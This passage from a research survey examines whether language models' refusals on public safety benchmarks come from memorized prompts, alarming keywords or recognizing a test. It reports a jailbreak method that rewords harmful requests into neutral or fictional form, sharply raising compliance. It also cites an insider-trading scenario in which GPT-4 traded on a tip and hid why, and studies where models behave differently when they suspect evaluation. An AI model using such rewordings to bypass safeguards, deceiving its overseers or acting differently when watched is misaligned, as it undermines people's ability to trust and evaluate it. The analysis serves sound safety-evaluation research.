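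There is no comparable record for Qwen3-8B, so Wedd infers its exposure from the size and variety of its training data and from how long AdvBench has been public. Nemotron, which has documented exposure to AdvBench-derived prompts, appears to have complied with 43 percent of AdvBench, while Qwen3-8B refused 85 percent. If exposure did raise Nemotron's refusal rate on AdvBench, D understates the effect in Qwen3-8B. But the result could equally mean that the amount and kind of safety tuning matter much more than whether the tuning data included AdvBench.

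The choice of new prompts matters just as much. In a supplementary test, Failure-First found that Nemotron complied with none of 15 other new prompts, compared with the same 43 percent of AdvBench prompts. The gap that serves as Wedd's baseline was therefore +33 points with one set of new prompts and −43 with another. The second set is very small, but the gaps differ so much that it is hard to treat either as the normal effect of new prompts.

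The comparison with Trinity is also inconclusive, because the paper gives two figures for Trinity, 88.1 percent and 56.7 percent, and does not explain why they differ. Qwen3-8B's excess is 32 points over the first and 63 points over the second. The paper also describes Qwen3-8B's gap as 2.7 times Nemotron's and 2.5 times Trinity's, but the percentages give ratios of 2.5 and 1.6.

Wedd finds the change of subject only partly plausible as an explanation, because the scenarios involve obvious physical harm and the same change applied to Nemotron. The comparison with Nemotron counts against this explanation only if robotics scenarios are equally difficult for both models. Safety tuning that consisted mostly of direct questions could leave one model much weaker than another on instructions to a machine. *Failure-First Embodied AI* (Wedd, 2026), the project's annual report, describes another robotics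 test in which none of 63 replies was an outright refusal. Near-total compliance may be common for this kind of prompt, in which case Qwen3-8B's 98 percent needs no special explanation.

The paper also contrasts Qwen3-8B with the much larger Qwen3.5, which complied with only 7 percent of new scenarios. But Wedd tested Qwen3.5 on just 28 scenarios, picked because another model had complied with all of them. The 7 percent figure counts 11 empty replies as refusals, though a content filter may have caused them. Wedd has no AdvBench result for Qwen3.5. A larger model from the same developer may handle such scenarios better, but that isn't evidence about what the smaller one memorized.

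### Errors in scoring

As *When Scanners Lie* (2026) notes, an attack success rate depends on the scoring rule. Wedd acknowledges that keyword matching is unreliable but argues that its errors cancel when the same method scores the same model on two sets of prompts. Failure-First's own data suggest otherwise. The project compared keyword labels with language models' judgments of 4,875 replies. These judgments did not confirm 67 percent of the "compliance" labels but contradicted only 7 percent of the "refusal" labels. The error rate for compliance labels ranged from 0 to 100 percent between models and also varied with the type of attack.

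Correcting these errors would probably shrink the gap, because almost all of Qwen3-8B's labels on the new scenarios are "compliance", which is unreliable, while most of its AdvBench labels are "refusal", which is fairly reliable. The 67 percent figure is too pessimistic for this correction, because many of the rejected labels belonged to harmless questions or failed gradings. On robotics prompts, Wedd's annual report gives a compliance rate of 94 percent by keywords and 72 percent by language-model grading. A similar correction would lower Qwen3-8B's compliance rate on the new scenarios to roughly 76 percent, still about 60 points above its AdvBench rate.

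Grading errors for the comparison model could change D more. In Failure-First's *Our First AdvBench Results*, the keyword search counted four refusals by a larger Nemotron model as compliance because the hosted version left out spaces, as in "Icannot". Nobody seems to have checked whether this also happened with the smaller Nemotron. If ten of its 13 "compliant" AdvBench replies were refusals, its gap would double to 67 points and D would fall from 50 to about 16.

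The AdvBench figure for Qwen3-8B varies too. Wedd reports 9 compliant replies out of 59, but an earlier Failure-First report has 2 out of 60, with one unclear. The lower figure would support Wedd's case by widening the gap to 95 points, but the difference between the reports is another sign that the counts depend heavily on the run or the scoring.

The company that hosts a model can also affect the results. The project tested Qwen3-8B through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. Failure-First's *Did Qwen3 Fix AI Safety?* warns that refusals by Qwen3 models there could come from the platform's filters. A filter that caught blunt requests but missed long robotics scenarios would produce the gap that Wedd found, even if the model had memorized nothing. In a separate investigation, Failure-First traced an apparent compliance rate of zero for Qwen3 to error messages,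 which made up 75 of the 77 replies.

### The project's other reading of the gap

The earlier Failure-First report, which had results on both prompt sets only for Trinity, calls the evidence for overfitting "inconclusive". It instead uses the term "sophistication gap", meaning that models have learned to refuse direct requests, as their developers intended, but less direct ones get past them. A Failure-First summary that includes the Qwen3-8B results returns to overfitting as the explanation. Those results show a larger gap, but they come from the same scenarios and so have the same weakness.

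The sophistication explanation fits more of the evidence. It accounts for the gaps in all three chat models and for the difficulty of Young's indirect prompts, without assuming anything about the training data. It doesn't by itself explain why Qwen3-8B's gap is so much larger than Nemotron's, and training exposure could account for part of that difference. Wedd and the earlier report both suggest testing new prompts that are as direct as AdvBench's but have different harmful content, which could separate the two explanations.

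## Rewording published prompts while keeping the harmful aim

Young and Wedd changed both the requests and their style, so either change could explain the gaps they found. Two other groups kept the request roughly constant and changed the wording, with opposite results. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming language from AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, and ten models that had refused nearly all the originals answered most of the new versions. The Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, published in January 2026, covers 200 rewordings of one published scenario about insider trading. Some models broke the law most often on the published text and almost never on much shorter versions.

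### Near-duplicates in AdvBench

Before rewording the prompts, Golchin and Wetter measured how repetitive they were, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. More than 70 percent of AdvBench prompts had a similarity above 0.9 to another prompt in the set, and more than 11 percent had a similarity above 0.99. Equally large samples of school mathematics problems were much less repetitive. Prompts above the 0.9 threshold tended to share both sentence structure and aim, so the researchers randomly kept one from each group of similar prompts, which left 207 of AdvBench's roughly 500 instructions. The same filter removed none of HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors.

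Near-duplicates can distort a refusal rate. Suppose six of a test's ten prompts are versions of one request to forge a concert ticket, and the other four are all different. A model that declines all six versions and two of the other prompts has a refusal rate of 80 percent, but it has declined only three of the five distinct requests, or 60 percent.

They also make the rate look more precise than it is. If a model always treats the prompts in a group alike, and group i contains mᵢ prompts, the effective number of test items is

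n_eff = (Σ mᵢ)² / Σ mᵢ².

In the example, this is 100 / (36 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.5. The ten prompts give about as much information as two or three unrelated ones, because six of them make the same forgery request.

A rough estimate from the published figures puts AdvBench's effective number of prompts at around 110. If 30 percent of its 500 prompts have no near-duplicate, they make up 150 of the 207 left after deduplication, and the other 57 represent about 350 prompts, or six each. At a refusal rate of 95 percent, the margin of error would be about ±4 points, compared with ±2 for 500 independent prompts. Real models don't treat all near-duplicates alike, so the true effective number is probably between 110 and 500.

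Training on AdvBench once exposes a model to some requests about six times in slightly different words, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that repeated items widened the gap between familiar and new ones. Splitting AdvBench at random into training and test halves also leaves close copies in both.

### Results after removing the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter wrote a few examples by hand and had GPT-5.1 rewrite the rest of the prompts the same way. The rewriting both replaced words that had negative or sensitive associations with neutral ones and moved the request from the real world to a fictional or abstract setting while keeping the details. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the original prompts and after one rewrite.

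| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 | 82.6 | 11.0 | 78.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4 | 79.7 | 8.5 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4 | 17.9 | 90.8 | 36.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 81.2 | 0.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1 | 91.8 | 14.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 89.4 | 5.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3 | 92.3 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
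| GLM 5.1 | 0.5 | 87.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5 | 85.0 | 4.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 95.7 | 0.5 | 83.0 |
| Mean | 3.9 | 87.5 | 10.6 | 79.1 |

An earlier version of the paper covered only the first seven models. Its averages were slightly different, at 5.4 and 86.8 percent for AdvBench and 13.8 and 79.8 percent for HarmBench.

A model's score on the original prompts poorly predicts its score on the reworded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no harmful replies to the original AdvBench prompts but the most of any model to the reworded versions. On HarmBench, GPT-4o went from one harmful reply in 200 to the highest rate in the group. Grok 4 scored by far the worst on the originals but close to average on the reworded prompts.

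The researchers then tested their rewriting method on StrongREJECT, a third public dataset, which they had not used when designing it. They excluded the 25 of its 313 prompts that came directly from AdvBench. Rewriting the remaining 288 raised the average attack success rate from 3.5 to 88.1 percent.

Most of the models ran with little or no extended reasoning, which may have made it harder to detect an aim the prompt only implied. Several also date from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models.

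### Whether a fictional setting preserves the harm

The result means little if rewording removed the prompts' harmful aim. A story about a con artist is a guide to fraud only if it contains instructions that would work outside the story. To check this, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-4o describe the harmful aim of each original prompt. GPT-5.1 then judged how far each reply served that aim and, separately, whether its details would work in reality with reasonable adjustments. A reply to a reworded prompt counted as a success only if it was both unsafe and practical, while a reply to an original prompt only had to be unsafe. Because the rule was stricter for reworded prompts, it can't by itself have produced the increase.

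The practicality condition excluded almost nothing. GPT-5.1 rated about 99 percent of the unsafe replies to reworded AdvBench prompts as practical, so either the fictional answers do carry over to the real world or the judge was lenient. Three human experts reviewed 100 replies, and their majority verdict matched GPT-5.1's on practicality in 94 cases and on safety in 90. This is limited evidence that the judge was accurate. If nearly every reply in the sample was practical, a judge that called everything practical would have matched the experts about as often. The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often, with pairs agreeing on average 77 percent of the time on practicality and 82 percent on safety. And because GPT-5.1 had also rewritten the prompts, it may have recognized the original aim in a reply more readily than an independent judge would.

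Rewriting harmless prompts in the same way would show how often the judge finds harm where there is none. Testing the two changes separately would show how much of the effect comes from the fictional setting alone. Many developers let their models write crime fiction, so some of these replies may reflect a permissive policy on stories rather than a failure to detect the harm.

These doubts are more about how large the increase is than whether there was one. If the judge was wrong about half of the successes, the average success rate for reworded AdvBench prompts would still be about 44 percent, eleven times the rate for the originals.

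Golchin and Wetter may also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They work for Labelbox, a data-labeling company that could benefit from demand for new safety data. Labelbox's *The AI Safety Illusion* is a copy of their summary on the company's blog.

### Cues or memory

The experiment can't distinguish cue-based refusals from memorized ones, because the rewriting removed both the alarming words and most of the original text. A refusal that depended on either would have failed. The case for cues rests partly on other evidence, such as the finding that Kim and Kim's models refused nearly all of AdvBench without training on it.

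The uniformity of the results also favors the cue explanation. All ten models, which come from eight developers, show a large increase on both AdvBench and HarmBench. For memorization to explain this, all eight developers would have had to train on both sets or on close copies. The cue explanation requires only that they trained on some bluntly worded harmful requests. Golchin and Wetter suggest that developers' safety training and internal tests rely on the same kinds of alarming words as the public datasets, which could be true even if no developer trained on a public prompt.

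A third version of each prompt, with new sentences but the same alarming words, would distinguish between the two explanations. If models still refused it, their refusals would not depend on the published text.

Models that rely on surface features also refuse harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) extends this point to requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules. A model that reacts to the rule-breaking itself will refuse these requests whatever the rule is.

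### One insider-trading scenario in 200 versions

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published the scenario in November 2023. A language model plays a trading agent at a company close to bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy to discover insider trading. In the original experiments, GPT-4 often made the trade and then hid why. Nobody orders the model to make this trade, so the scenario tests how it decides under pressure more than whether it refuses a request.

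The Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, has run two experiments on the effect of rewording this scenario. The first, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), tested 36 altered versions on seven models, with 300 runs per version. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently refused to trade. Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B often traded, and all four broke the law more often on the published text than on average across the altered versions. The researchers had expected the opposite, because developers could have used such a well-known scenario in safety training.

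For the second rewording experiment, the foundation wrote 200 variants, 50 in each of four lengths: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. It ran each variant 100 times on each of eight models. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in more than 85 percent of runs on the published text and in about 1 percent on the much shorter variants. Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31 percent of runs on the published text, but almost never on the much shorter variants and very rarely on the much longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade.

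The report is inconsistent about Llama 3.3's violation rate on much longer prompt variants. One passage gives it as near zero, while others describe it as high and erratic. The second description is probably right, since it appears with the model's detailed results.

If declining to trade counts as a refusal, Llama 3.3's old-new gap between the published text and the much shorter variants is about −84 points. Golchin and Wetter's rewording changed refusals by almost as much in the opposite direction. The contrast is partly due to the starting points. Models gave almost no harmful replies to the AdvBench originals, so rewording could hardly lower that rate, while Llama 3.3's rate was already above 85 percent on the published scenario and had little room to rise. The purposes also differed, since Golchin and Wetter set out to remove whatever triggers a refusal and the foundation did not.

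The Aithos Foundation interprets Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record as evidence that the model follows a general rule. That is plausible, but all 200 variants use the same story, so a model that had learned to avoid the trade only in that story, in any wording, would also score zero.

### How exposure could make a model less safe

Safety tuning normally pairs a published prompt with a refusal, so this exposure should make the model safer. But pretraining on the paper itself could make it less safe. A model in pretraining learns to continue text, and the paper follows this scenario with a description of an AI that trades on the tip and lies about it. A model trained on such passages might continue the scenario the same way.

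Henselmans and Prinzhorn offer this as one of two possible explanations for their result. The original researchers had tried to prevent it by marking their data with a canary string, a distinctive code that lets developers filter text out of training data. The other explanation is that the original wording contains hints that people don't notice but that push several models toward the trade, and rewording happens to remove those hints.

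The evidence for training exposure is weak. Claude Haiku 3 should not have seen the published prompt in training, yet it too broke the law more often on the published text and on variants of similar length than on much shorter or longer ones. The foundation suggests that this combination of length, structure and framing is unusually good at eliciting misconduct. That could also explain the newer models' results. If the original researchers adjusted the scenario until it worked on GPT-4, almost any rewording would weaken it, whether or not a later model had seen the original.

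Changing the company name gives another reason to doubt that the model was recalling the published text. Llama 3.3 made the trade in 77.3 percent of runs when it worked for WhiteStone, the company in that text. The rate fell to 43.0 percent with Meridian Partners but rose to 88.3 percent with Phoenix Asset Management. The 11-point rise is larger than its margin of error of about 6 points. If the model were recalling the text, a new name should have lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

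Prompt length could also explain the results of the second experiment. Llama 2 made the trade more often as the prompts got longer, and its rate on the published text was not unusual for a prompt of that length. Much shorter versions may also lose details that affect the model's decision. Scheurer and colleagues found that the pressure to perform, the instructions about breaking the law and the chance of getting caught all affect how often a model trades. A version that leaves out some of the pressure gives the model less reason to break the law, so Llama 3.3's 1 percent rate on short variants may reflect an easier situation.

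Reworded variants of about the same length as the original make a fairer comparison. Qwen 3 broke the law about as often on these as on the published text, which is hard to explain by memory of the exact wording. Memory of the story could explain it, but not why the rate fell on the much longer variants. Llama 3.3 broke the law less often on average on variants of similar length than on the original, but its rates varied widely between variants. A hundred runs measure the rate for the published text fairly well, but that is only one text. To judge whether it is unusual, one would need to know how many of the 100 similar variants had a rate at least as high.

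*Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (Henselmans and Libert, 2026), a shorter account of the second experiment, suggests that some newer models have learned the rule but still tend to break it when a prompt is close to the published wording. The paper leaves the cause open. A researcher could test exposure directly by training two copies of a small model, one with the paper in its data and one without, and comparing them on the original prompt and on variants of the same length.

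### Refusing because the prompt looks like a test

A model might also refuse a published prompt because it recognizes the prompt as a test. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and sometimes note there that the user may be testing them. If old prompts look more like tests than fresh ones, this recognition could produce a positive old-new gap without any memorized refusals. Exposure could still contribute by teaching a model what benchmark prompts look like.

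Qwen3-32B refused more often when its reasoning mentioned being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) selected the 55 adversarial prompts from the FORTRESS safety dataset that drew the most remarks about testing, and ran each one 500 times. The model refused in 35 percent of runs where its reasoning did not mention a test, 43 percent where it described a test of the model's abilities, and 80 percent where it described a test of the model's safety.

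About two thirds of the runs contained no such remark. If the whole association were causal, removing every remark would lower the overall refusal rate from about 44 to 35 percent, even on prompts chosen because they elicit such remarks. The true effect may well be smaller, because a blatantly harmful request can cause both the suspicion and the refusal.

The researchers also inserted sentences into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. The model refused about 22 points more often after a sentence about testing its ability to refuse than after one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite result, apparently a mix-up of refusal and compliance.) What a model thinks a test measures can therefore affect refusals as much as whether it suspects a test.

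Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained a classifier to detect from a model's activations whether its reasoning treated the prompt as a test. They then edited the weights of three models to strengthen or weaken that signal. On 100 HarmBench prompts, 23 percent of QwQ-32B's replies originally showed awareness of a test, compared with 13 percent for Qwen3-32B and 7 percent for a distilled Qwen model. Weakening the signal reduced all three figures to zero, while strengthening it raised them to 55, 64 and 19 percent.

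Yet Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models carried out the harmful HarmBench requests. This result counts against the idea that HarmBench refusals depend mainly on recognizing a test, but it doesn't exclude a modest effect. They warn that their judge may have missed partial compliance in long replies. With 100 prompts, they could also have missed a change of several percentage points. And if test awareness affected only the replies that showed signs of it, removing it could have changed at most 23, 13 and 7 percent of the replies.

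They then tested the models on 150 pairs of simple tool-use tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, where compliance is easier to detect. One task in each pair named a real institution and the other an obviously invented one. The table shows the percentage of tasks naming a real institution that the models carried out.

| Model | Awareness weakened | Unmodified | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
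| QwQ-32B | 28.8 | 36.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8 | 20.1 | 22.2 |
| Distilled Qwen | 9.4 | 12.0 | 27.5 |

Only Qwen3-32B seemed to have been held back by awareness of a test, since its compliance doubled when the researchers weakened the signal. The other two models complied less when the researchers weakened the signal and much more when they strengthened it. All three unmodified models also carried out the tasks more often when the institutions were invented, QwQ-32B in 70 percent of cases. A model may be more willing to help if it thinks a request is an exercise, because nobody would be harmed. Recognizing a test could therefore either narrow or widen the old-new gap.

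Editing a model in this way may also alter refusal directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity changed when the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and fixed them at their usual level for other text. Mentions of a test almost disappeared, and refusals on SORRY-Bench became less frequent. But refusals also fell on questions where the reasoning mentioned no test with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 of these neurons lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.5 percent.

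They then repeated the intervention but kept the part of each layer's output along the model's refusal direction. This undid about half of the drop in refusals, so the neurons linked to test awareness also directly increase refusals. Loss of the written remarks explained 4 to 10 percent of the drop, with a margin of error that includes zero. The remaining 39 to 47 percent could come from awareness that the model did not state or from other side effects.

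QwQ-32B refused a set of harmful tool-use tasks less often when Feng and colleagues suppressed its test awareness, but refused similar tasks more often when Abdelnabi and Salem did so. The tasks and methods differed, and at least one of the results probably comes more from side effects of editing the model than from any change in whether it recognized a test.

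## Writing new prompts that match the old ones

In all the comparisons so far, the new prompts differed from the old ones in wording or style as well as in age. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) developed a method for removing differences in wording and style. After a benchmark is public, they write a second set of items that could have come from the same source, and they accept it only if four tests find no difference between the two sets. They call the second set a retro-holdout. An ordinary holdout matches the rest of its dataset by construction, because it is a random part that the dataset's makers keep from model developers, but a retro-holdout is written later by other people, who have to show that it matches.

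### The four tests

The writers draw a random item from the public set and write a new one on a closely related topic with a similar sentence structure. They also imitate the original's flaws, such as mistakes and a focus on Western countries, and leave out anything that happened after its release. Haimes and colleagues did all of this without language models, which was slow but kept patterns typical of model writing out of the text.

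To compare difficulty, Haimes and colleagues gave both sets to models trained before the benchmark came out. These models can't have seen either set, so if the sets are equally hard, their accuracy should be the same on both, apart from chance. But such models are weak, and may score the same even if one set is harder. Haimes and colleagues compare them to a schoolchild who may get the same score on two mathematics tests, one of which includes university questions, because the harder questions on each are out of reach. The researchers therefore gave the models example questions, a more helpful prompt and permission to choose several answers.

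The next test measures how similar the items within each set are by averaging the cosine similarity of their embeddings over all pairs. It then shuffles the two sets together and splits them at random 10,000 times. If the items in one set are more alike than those in nearly all the random splits, the sets don't match. In an earlier workshop paper, Haimes and colleagues required the p-values of both sets to lie between 5 and 95 percent.

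For the prediction test, they fine-tune BERT, a small language model from 2018, to label items as old or new, and test it on items it hasn't seen. If the new items match the old ones, it should be right about half the time. In the last test, crowdworkers study ten labeled items from each set, then try to pick the one new item from each group of three. They should succeed a third of the time. A set fails any of these tests if the difference is significant at the 5 percent level.

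Haimes and colleagues used the method on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, such as the belief that tomato juice removes the smell of a skunk. Their new set matches its largest category, Misconceptions, and passed all four tests:

| Test | Expected for matching sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, GPT-NeoX 20B | No gap | −1.3 ± 2.8 points |
| Difficulty, Babbage-002 | No gap | −1.2 ± 7.4 points |
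| Difficulty, Davinci-002 | No gap | −3.3 ± 8.0 points |
| Similarity within each set | p-values from 5 to 95% | 6.7% (old), 93.5% (new) |
| BERT's accuracy | 50% | 53.7 ± 3.3% |
| Crowdworkers' accuracy | 33.3% | 31.3 ± 7.1% |

The sets narrowly passed the similarity test. The difficulty test is a bigger concern because, with margins of up to 8 points, the sets could differ by several points and still pass. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and small sets pass more easily than large ones. The researchers also expect to revise a set repeatedly until it passes, which makes passing by chance more likely than the 5 percent threshold implies.

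Still, a carefully made set can fail these tests. GSM1k is a commissioned copy of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and was matched to it on features such as the number of solution steps. Haimes and colleagues ran their tests on the 50 GSM1k problems then public. The problems failed the similarity test, and BERT could tell them from the originals slightly but significantly better than chance.

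*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets much the same standard for contamination research. Without contamination, someone who sees only the text should be unable to guess which set an item came from. Sets from different periods or websites fail this standard, and so would Young and Wedd's new prompts. It is stricter than a refusal test needs, since BERT might detect a difference in punctuation that has no effect on refusals, but nobody knows in advance which differences are harmless.

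### How far TruthfulQA scores were inflated

Haimes and colleagues tested twenty models on both sets, including GPT-4 and models from the Claude 3, Mistral and Gemma families. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Not every gap was statistically significant.

The paper doesn't state how many questions either set contains, so readers can't work out the margins of error. With 100 questions in each set and scores of 80 and 65 percent, the margin of error on the gap would be about ±12 points. A 16-point gap would exceed that margin, but Mistral's 8.5-point gap would not. The paper concludes that any significant gap must come from exposure or some other effect of the benchmark being public. This conclusion is too strong, because the old models were only a loose test of difficulty.

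The size of the gap also didn't track word-for-word recall, the most direct sign of exposure. In an earlier study by another group, Mistral 7B filled in a missing wrong answer exactly in 15 percent of TruthfulQA items, GPT-4 in 12 percent and GPT-3.5 in 10 percent. Mistral 7B had the highest rate but the smallest gap, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

These are old models. Parts of the new set went online in January 2024, so it is reliable only for models whose training data ends before then, which rules out current ones. The result also can't be generalized to refusals, because TruthfulQA measures truthfulness and each question needs its own answer, as in NOHARM. The 16-point gap is therefore little help in estimating the gap on AdvBench.

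### Matching one category of AdvBench or Do-Not-Answer

A tester who wants a retro-holdout for the forgery requests in AdvBench should have people write it, closely copying the style of the old prompts, including the commands and alarming words. For example, a request for a guide to forging a concert ticket might be matched with a request for a guide to forging a parking permit.

Because the new prompts keep the cues, a model that reacts to the word "forging" will refuse both sets. The gap between the old and new sets therefore measures almost only memorized refusals. If the gap is close to zero, the model probably doesn't depend on having seen the exact prompts, but it may still depend on their vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter's rewordings show what happens without the cues, but they can't isolate memory.

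It is harder to decide how similar the new prompts should be to the old ones. A model that memorized the request about concert tickets may also refuse the one about parking permits because the two are nearly identical, and then the gap in refusals between old and new prompts wouldn't reveal the memorization. Less similar topics avoid this problem but make it harder to keep the difficulty equal. A tester could write two new sets, one more similar to the old prompts than the other, and check whether refusals fall as similarity decreases.

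AdvBench's many near-duplicates would cause trouble in the similarity test, because people writing new prompts naturally avoid repeating themselves. An early draft of the TruthfulQA set had this problem because it was less repetitive than the original. Removing the near-duplicates from AdvBench first would be better than imitating them, since they add little information.

GPT-4 drafted the questions in Do-Not-Answer, so human writers would have to imitate a language model. Using the same 2023 version of GPT-4 with the same invented chat history would match the originals more closely, if that version is still available. Haimes and colleagues had a similar problem with TruthfulQA, which filtered its "adversarial" questions with a version of GPT-3 that no longer exists. Their retro-holdout therefore covers only the other questions.

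It would be hardest to check that the new prompts are as difficult as the old ones. AdvBench appeared in July 2023 and Do-Not-Answer a month later, so the models used for the check would have to be older than that. But chat models from that time already refused almost all of AdvBench, while base models without safety tuning refuse very little. Refusal rates that close to 0 or 100 percent would hide a difference in difficulty, as in the example of the schoolchild.

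One solution would be to make models that refuse about half of the prompts. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and a tester could give it a small amount of safety tuning with examples based on Anthropic's 2022 data, as Bianchi and colleagues did. Such a model could not have seen either prompt set, and its refusal rate could rise or fall. The drawback is that, for a model that refuses half the prompts, a margin of ±5 points on the difference in difficulty requires about 770 prompts per set. Even then, the prompts that are hard for a lightly tuned LLaMA may not be the hard ones for a current model.

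### How many prompts a five-point gap requires

Even perfectly matched sets will give slightly different refusal rates by chance. Let p₁ be the true refusal rate on old prompts and p₂ the rate on new ones. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 percent significance level, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. For a gap of five points, this gives:

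| Refusal rate, old prompts | Refusal rate, new prompts | Prompts needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 210 |
| 95% | 90% | 430 |
| 90% | 85% | 680 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |

The fixed number of old prompts limits what the test can detect. Do-Not-Answer has 132 questions on illegal activities. If a model refuses 95 percent of them, the uncertainty in that rate is too large to reliably detect a five-point gap, no matter how many new prompts are added. With 132 prompts in each set, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect is about ten points. If the model refuses 99 percent of the old prompts, about 230 new ones are enough to detect a five-point gap.

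AdvBench has 207 prompts left after near-duplicates are removed. Even with all 207 pooled, detecting a drop in refusal rate from 95 to 90 percent would take about 1,000 new prompts. A single category would contain far fewer old prompts, so a tester would have to measure the gap in each category and average the results.

Pairing can reduce these numbers. Each new prompt is modeled on a particular old one, so a tester can count the pairs in which the model refuses only one prompt. If that happens in 8 percent of pairs, about 240 pairs are enough to detect a five-point gap. However, the more similar the paired prompts are, the more likely the model is to apply a memorized refusal to both.

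Comparing two models requires more prompts. Suppose the exposed model refuses 95 percent of old prompts and 90 percent of new ones, while the unexposed model refuses 90 percent of both. If all the replies are independent, detecting this five-point D requires about 1,000 prompts per set. The real number would be somewhat lower because models tend to fail on the same prompts.

### SSP-Bench

Recent benchmarks use language models to write many prompts quickly. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new test items for safety, privacy and other areas each time it is built. For safety, the generator receives a few existing red-teaming prompts and reports of real incidents. It is instructed to write new prompts that differ from the examples but cover the same or related harms. The new prompts must be direct, one to three sentences long and free of role play.

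That is close to how a retro-holdout is made, but the finished benchmark isn't one. Of its 1,768 safety prompts, 938 are variants the researchers made by altering other prompts. Two of the three safety prompts printed as examples use a fictional setting, despite the instruction to be direct. The researchers also deliberately made the set harder by selecting prompts that many models failed and that separated strong models from weak ones.

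Deniz and colleagues compare each model's score on the new prompts with its score on an existing leaderboard. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93.8 to 51.7 percent, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.6 to 99.1 percent. These changes don't measure the gap between old and new prompts, because the leaderboard score averages nine tests, two of which check replies for harmful language rather than refusal. Models that often refuse tend to do badly on those two, which helps explain Qwen's low leaderboard score.

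Model rankings on the new prompts were unrelated to those on the full leaderboard (rank correlation −0.02) but agreed fairly well with those on the seven refusal tests alone (0.67). So the older refusal tests still help predict how models handle new prompts. But as with NOHARM, a correlation can't rule out inflation that raises every model's score equally. Agreement was weaker for the test based on Anthropic's red-teaming data (0.40). Training exposure could explain this, but so could scores bunched near 100 percent.

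The choice of judge would complicate calculating a gap from these data. In a comparison of two judges, one rated Llama 3.3 70B's replies safe for 26 percent of the prompts and the other for 86 percent. The first is the benchmark's main judge, yet the main results give 51.7 percent for the model, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### SafetyFlow

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process in *SafetyFlow*. Seven AI agents sorted, generated, paraphrased and filtered prompts, producing a benchmark of 23,446 prompts in four days. They drew on a pool of two million texts, of which 47.6 percent came from existing datasets, 30.9 percent from language models, and the rest from websites. The existing datasets included Do-Not-Answer and SALAD-Bench, which itself contains questions from Do-Not-Answer, so some prompts could have entered the pool by two routes.

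One agent rewrites the prompts in different voices, such as an angry teacher's or a sarcastic gambler's. Another removes any prompt too similar to one already in the set. A recycled prompt may therefore remain in the set in new words that a search for exact matches would miss. The agents then try the prompts on several models and drop those that never produce a harmful reply. Without this filter the benchmark would have had 69,436 prompts, so it removes about two thirds of them. As with SALAD-Bench's attack-enhanced subset, the filter would be especially likely to remove prompts with memorized refusals.

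Zhu and colleagues report no comparison of refusals on recycled and new prompts. They could have made one before filtering, while the set still included the recycled prompts that every model refused, if the agents had recorded where each prompt came from.

### Why generated prompts may keep the old cues

A generator given old red-teaming prompts as examples and told to be direct will tend to reuse their verbs and sentence patterns. Even without examples, the harmful requests a model writes partly reflect the public prompts in its training data. Newly generated prompts can therefore have an old style, as with SALAD-Bench's generated questions. Novelty filters don't necessarily prevent this. Deniz and colleagues remove near-duplicates, keep a minimum distance between selected prompts, and favor prompts far from those in the existing benchmark. But all three steps compare embeddings, which mostly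 reflect meaning, so a request on a new subject could pass even if it keeps an old verb and sentence pattern.

Some developers also use similar language models to write safety-tuning data. The tested model may then, in effect, have already been exposed to the test prompts, even when they are new.

One result from SSP-Bench suggests that cues still matter on its new prompts. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also refused more of a separate set of harmless questions containing sensitive terms (a rank correlation of 0.84). Qwen3.5-27B handled 99.1 percent of the harmful prompts safely but answered only 83.9 percent of the harmless ones. Reacting to alarming words would produce this pattern, though general caution could too.

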